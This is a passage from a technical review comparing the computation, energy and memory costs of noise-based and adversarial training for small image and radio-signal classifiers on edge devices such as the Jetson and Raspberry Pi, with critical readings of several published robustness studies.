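The figures in the next table are calculated from an assumed ten minutes per ordinary epoch, which is realistic for a small device. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation with an Edge AI Inference Accelerator* (2026) reports 13.70 milliseconds per training sample for a ResNet-18 on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer with a graphics processor. At that speed, one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images takes 11.4 minutes.

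| Training | Minutes per epoch, from forward-backward passes | Minutes per epoch, from units of one forward pass | Hours for 30 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Fresh noise | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Single-step adversarial | 20 | 17 | 8 to 10 |
| PGD-10 | 110 | 77 | 38 to 55 |
| Ten fixed copies | 100 (110 with the clean image) | 100 (110) | 50 to 55 |

The more detailed count gives lower times for the gradient methods because an attack step doesn't compute weight derivatives. At the 700 epochs Chernyak's group used for CIFAR-10, training on ten fixed copies would take the device 49 days. Training with fresh noise takes three to five hours less than single-step training, but it loses nearly all the robustness that the gradient step provides.

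Hardware can matter more than the training method. *Accelerated Training on Low-Power Edge Devices* (2025) found that a Jetson Nano trained a ResNet-18 about ten times as fast on its graphics processor as on its main processor, at similar power. According to *PowerTrain* (2024), a Raspberry Pi 5, which trains only on its main processor, is about a hundred times slower than a Jetson AGX Orin. A device that slow may struggle with ordinary training, and even more with adversarial training that takes ten attack steps per image.

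Fixed copies also take up storage. A CIFAR-10 image occupies 3,072 bytes at 8 bits per value, so ten copies of all 50,000 images fill about 1.5 gigabytes, or about 6 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers. The device can avoid this by storing a random seed and regenerating the same noise from the seed, the image number and the copy number. That takes very little computation, but the developer then has to change the training program, which removes the main convenience of fixed copies.

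Reading the copies is less of a problem. At 50 megabytes per second, a modest speed for a memory card, reading 1.5 gigabytes takes about 30 seconds, compared with 100 minutes of training. Storage speed could matter more with faster processors or larger images. For this reason, *Characterizing the Performance of Accelerated Jetson Edge Devices* (2025) studied storage media and data-loading stalls, along with training time and energy.

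### When only the last layers train

A developer can save computation by having the device retrain only the last layers. Ordinary training then takes little more than one forward pass per image, because the backward pass stops at the frozen layers. A gradient attack needs the gradient at the input, so each attack step still takes a full forward and backward pass.

The device can save even more by computing the frozen layers' output once for each image and storing it. This works for clean images and fixed copies, but not for fresh noise or attacks, which change the input in every epoch. If the last layers are small enough to ignore, the totals per image over 30 epochs are as follows (again, this is arithmetic):

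| Training of the last layers | Units of one forward pass |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, with stored outputs | 1 |
| Ten fixed copies, with stored outputs | 10 |
| Fresh noise | 30 |
| Single-step adversarial | 90 |
| PGD-10 | 630 |

When only the last layers are trained, using fixed noisy copies takes less computation than adding fresh noise. But the frozen layers would respond to an adversarial perturbation exactly as they did before, so only the last layers could learn to correct for it, and the gain in robustness may be small.

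Specialised chips could also make training on noise more practical than adversarial training. *Empowering On-Device Model Adaptation* combined a Raspberry Pi 5 with the Hailo-8L, a chip designed to run networks rather than train them. Together they took 6.04 milliseconds per sample for the ResNet-18, less than half the Jetson's time, and used 3.3 times less energy. If such a chip runs some layers without computing gradients, it can process noisy images like any others, but a white-box attack has to compute its gradients for those layers on other hardware.

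### Time and energy on a Jetson

No published study appears to compare random-perturbation training with adversarial training on the same small device. The closest measurements are in *Growing Efficient Accurate and Robust Neural Networks on the Edge* (2024). Sundaresha and Shanbhag trained networks on a Jetson Xavier NX using AugMix's random distortions and tested them only on corrupted images, not adversarial ones.

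AugMix increases training time considerably, so Sundaresha and Shanbhag developed a method called GEARnn to reduce it. The faster of its two versions works in four steps:

1. Train a very small network on clean images.
2. Enlarge the network once by adding channels to its layers.
3. Train the enlarged network on clean images.
4. Finish with a shorter period of training on randomly distorted images.

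The next table gives their CIFAR-100 results on the Jetson. The networks are MobileNet and VGG-19, cut down to 8% and 9% of their full size, and the corrupted images have the same kinds of corruption as those in CIFAR-10-C.

| Network | Training | Clean (%) | Corrupted (%) | Minutes | Energy (kJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet | Ordinary | 68.59 | 39.47 | 744 | 166 |
| MobileNet | AugMix | 69.24 | 54.84 | 1,333 | 586 |
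| MobileNet | GEARnn | 67.42 | 52.39 | 690 | 216 |
| VGG-19 | Ordinary | 67.92 | 40.49 | 714 | 187 |
| VGG-19 | AugMix | 70.07 | 56.68 | 2,016 | 678 |
| VGG-19 | GEARnn | 67.59 | 53.64 | 884 | 328 |

GEARnn kept most of AugMix's gain on corrupted images in about half the time. On CIFAR-10, it trained a VGG-19 at 5% of full size in 596 minutes, using 155 kilojoules. The network reached 92.07% accuracy on clean images and 83.45% on corrupted ones.

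Energy may be a tighter limit than time. Ordinary VGG-19 training uses 187 kilojoules (52 watt-hours), or about three full charges of a typical phone battery, and AugMix training would use about ten charges. A battery-powered device would therefore have to be plugged in while training, even without any defence.

The measurements also show that counting passes can mispredict training time and energy use. AugMix runs the clean image and two distorted versions through the network, so it should take about three times as much computation as ordinary training. Energy rose by a factor of 3.5 for MobileNet and 3.6 for VGG-19, but time rose only by factors of 1.8 and 2.8, probably because ordinary training of such small networks left part of the processor idle and the extra images used it. Noisy copies could also use this idle capacity. PGD steps have to run one after another, so the finer count probably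 underestimates how long PGD training takes relative to training on noisy copies.

Adding Gaussian noise to half the images might be a better choice than AugMix for such a device. In experiments by Kireev's group, it did almost as well as AugMix on CIFAR-10-C, though that test includes Gaussian noise. It needs only one pass per image, so on the Jetson it should take about as long as ordinary training, or roughly 714 minutes for the small VGG-19, compared with 2,016 for AugMix. The Gaussian noise time is an estimate, since Sundaresha and Shanbhag did not train on Gaussian noise.

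They also doubt that starting with clean images would help as much with noise or adversarial training. Gaussian noise and attacks change fine detail in an image, while AugMix and common corruptions, like the differences between clean images, mostly involve broader features. But Rusak's group successfully trained on Gaussian noise starting from a network already trained on clean ImageNet images, so at least some benefit probably carries over.

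### Training fewer weights

In *Adversarial Robustness of Distilled and Pruned Deep Learning-based Wireless Classifiers*, Baishya and Manoj (2024) tried to reduce the computation in adversarial training enough to run it on a device. Their networks identify which of 11 methods a radio signal uses to carry data. They generated half of the adversarial examples with PGD and half with FGSM, and they froze the largest layer, which left about 126,000 of the network's 2.83 million weights to train.

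If PGD takes ten steps, mixing the attacks reduces the average computation per adversarial example from 23 units to 14, including the weight update. Freezing the layer saves much less. In the usual design of this network, the layer contains 95% of the weights but accounts for only about 14% of the multiplications, because the convolutional layers reuse their weights at every position in the signal. The attack's gradients must also still pass through the frozen layer to reach the input. By this count, freezing saves about 5% of the computation in an ordinary training step and less than 1% in a PGD-10 step. It also saves about 32 megabytes of memory with a common optimiser that stores two extra values per weight.

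They compared a standard network with a distilled one, which also learned from the outputs of a larger network, and with a distilled network from which they removed most of the weights in the largest layer. All three then went through adversarial training. The results, for signals with ten times the power of the background noise, were:

| Network | Clean accuracy before (%) | Clean accuracy after (%) | Lead over the standard network under PGD |
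|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73.31 | 66.98 | – |
| Distilled | 77.97 | 75.61 | About 20 points |
| Distilled and pruned | 77.07 | 73.41 | About 20 points |

In the last column, the perturbation is as strong as the background noise. Baishya and Manoj also tested FGSM, FGM (a version of FGSM that limits the perturbation's Euclidean length), DeepFool and a universal perturbation that an attacker can add to any signal. This is a real robustness test, unlike the one for GEARnn. But they report no training times or energy use and did not run the training on a device with little computing power.

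Gradient masking may explain part of the lead. The network's logits were divided by 10 before computing probabilities during distillation, but not afterwards, which can leave the network overconfident. The later adversarial training may have corrected this, but attacking the logits directly would be a better check.

Baishya and Manoj did not compare their method with noise training, but their dataset already contains random noise, with power ranging from 100 times that of the signal to less than a fiftieth of it. Each signal has one noise draw, much like a single fixed noisy copy. They cite earlier work in which networks for this task were still highly vulnerable to attack, so noise in the training data doesn't seem to be enough for radio signals either.

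### Memory in federated learning

Too little memory can prevent a device from training at all. *FedProphet* (2024) argues that adversarial training needs large networks to achieve both high accuracy and strong robustness, and that phones and other common devices may lack the memory to train them. A device can move data between memory and storage during training, but slow storage causes long delays. *FADE* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead splits the network into modules, so that each device runs adversarial training on only one module per round.

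Random noise would shorten the training but would not solve the problem of limited memory. Training with noise still has to store a large network's weights and intermediate values, just as ordinary training does. A gradient attack doesn't need much more memory than that, because the device can reuse the same space for each step.

### Noise from a lower voltage

Noise can also come from the hardware. Omidi, Tahmasivand and colleagues (2026), in *Faults That Fortify*, lowered the supply voltage of a graphics card during training, which saves power but makes some calculations slightly wrong. These errors perturb the forward pass, the backward pass and the weight updates instead of the input, and they require no extra computation.

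Omidi and colleagues trained LeNet, VGG-6 and MobileNetV3 on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using both ordinary and PGD training. They then attacked all the networks at normal voltage with 100 steps of white-box PGD. The networks trained at low voltage were more robust with both kinds of training, though the gain was noticeably smaller for MobileNetV3. Omidi and colleagues show robust accuracy only in charts and do not report training times.

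| Network | Normal voltage | Lowered voltage | Reported power saving | Saving if power follows voltage squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MobileNetV3 | 1.031 | 0.806 | 38.8% | 38.9% |
| VGG-6 | 1.031 | 0.837 | 33.9% | 34.1% |

The reported savings are so close to the formula's results that Omidi's group may have calculated them instead of measuring them. The formula covers only the power used to switch transistors, so the saving for the whole card is probably smaller. The card was an RTX 3090 in a server, which uses far more power than a Jetson, and small devices may not be able to lower their voltage as much.

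The claimed robustness is hard to explain. Most of the errors affected the least significant digits of a number and hardly changed the accuracy of a trained network. Developers routinely train with 16-bit numbers, which causes much larger rounding errors in the same calculations, and this isn't known to make networks robust. Tiny errors also change the course of training, so two runs can differ in robustness by chance. Repeating each run with several random seeds, and adding a run with simulated errors of the same size, would show whether the low voltage helps.

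### Small vision networks

Two studies tested defences on the kinds of image network that developers choose for phones and cameras, but neither tested random-perturbation training.

*Integrated Robust Optimization for Lightweight Transformer Models in Low-Resource Scenarios* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studied adversarial training on MobileViT, a small network that combines convolutions with a transformer. Training was unstable, with overfitting and sudden jumps in the loss. Limiting the size of the gradients and unfreezing the layers one at a time made it more stable. The largest version, with about 5.5 million weights, went from 0% to 47.59% accuracy under PGD on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255.

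With TRADES, the same network reportedly reached 92.38% accuracy on clean images and 81.29% under PGD-10. The 81.29% is not believable at a budget of 8/255, because no model on the RobustBench leaderboard scores that high, even with a far larger network. Huang and colleagues may have used a smaller budget, as they did for another of their methods (2/255), or the attack may have been weak.

The researchers halved the time for an epoch of PGD-10 training from 90 to 45 minutes and attribute this to a faster program for loading and resizing images. But when they tested that program separately, it cut the loading time for an epoch by less than half a minute, from 28.6 seconds to 1.2. Either something else explains most of the difference, or the test left out much of the loading time. They also enlarged the images from 32 × 32 to 256 × 256 pixels, so the network processed 64 times as many pixels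 in every attack step. Training on smaller images might save more time than replacing the attack with noise.

The study's low-resource device was a Xiaomi 11 phone, which ran the finished network but did no training, so the extra computation required for adversarial training did not affect it. Noise training might still help MobileViT with damaged images. On Tiny-ImageNet-C, its largest version had an average error of 61%, compared with 55% for an ordinary vision transformer of about the same size.

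*Preprocessing Failure and Adversarial Detection in Depthwise-Separable Edge Vision Systems* (Mukta, Sanjida and colleagues, 2026) tests defences that need no training, such as blurring or compressing an image before classifying it. It compares ResNet50 with MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks that use depthwise-separable convolutions. These filter each channel separately and then mix the channels, whereas an ordinary convolution combines neighbouring pixels and channels in one operation. For a 3 × 3 filter with 128 input and 128 output channels, separating the two steps cuts the multiplications per pixel from 147,456 to 17,536.

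Mukta's group attacked 500 images with FGSM and counted how many of the successfully attacked images each defence restored to the correct label. At the smallest budget, the best results were:

| Network | Best defence | Correct labels restored (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | Fewer brightness levels | 52.23 |
| MobileNetV2 | Blur, then JPEG compression | 25.99 |
| EfficientNetB0 | Blur or JPEG compression | 0.60 |

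Even these figures overstate how well the defences work, because the attacker didn't know about them. The defences' problem is limited effectiveness rather than computation, since running them took less than a millisecond per image, compared with 390 to 844 milliseconds for the networks on an ordinary processor.

The comparison does not prove that depthwise-separable convolutions are the cause, because the three networks differ in many other ways and the EfficientNetB0 result may come from an error in the setup. The reported distortion of EfficientNetB0's attacked images was the same at every budget and so large that the images would have been unrecognisable. Mukta and colleagues attribute this to the network's internal input scaling and leave the distortion figures out of their image-quality comparison, but keep its robustness results.

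The networks had also never trained on processed images. A median filter, which replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, lowered EfficientNetB0's accuracy on clean images by 44.8 points, so it was unlikely to restore many attacked images. Training on blurred, compressed or noisy images might make these defences work better, as training with noise did for the defences that Dziedzic and Krishnan tested.

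There is also evidence that depthwise-separable convolutions can be compatible with robustness. Dbouk and Shanbhag's *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions for Adversarially Robust and Efficient Neural Networks* presents a way to replace a trained network's ordinary convolutions with a more general depthwise-separable form. Their poster, *Generalized Depthwise-Separable Convolutions*, reports that this makes networks much faster on small devices while preserving their robust accuracy, without further training. A developer could therefore run adversarial training on a server and convert the network afterwards, so that the device does no training.
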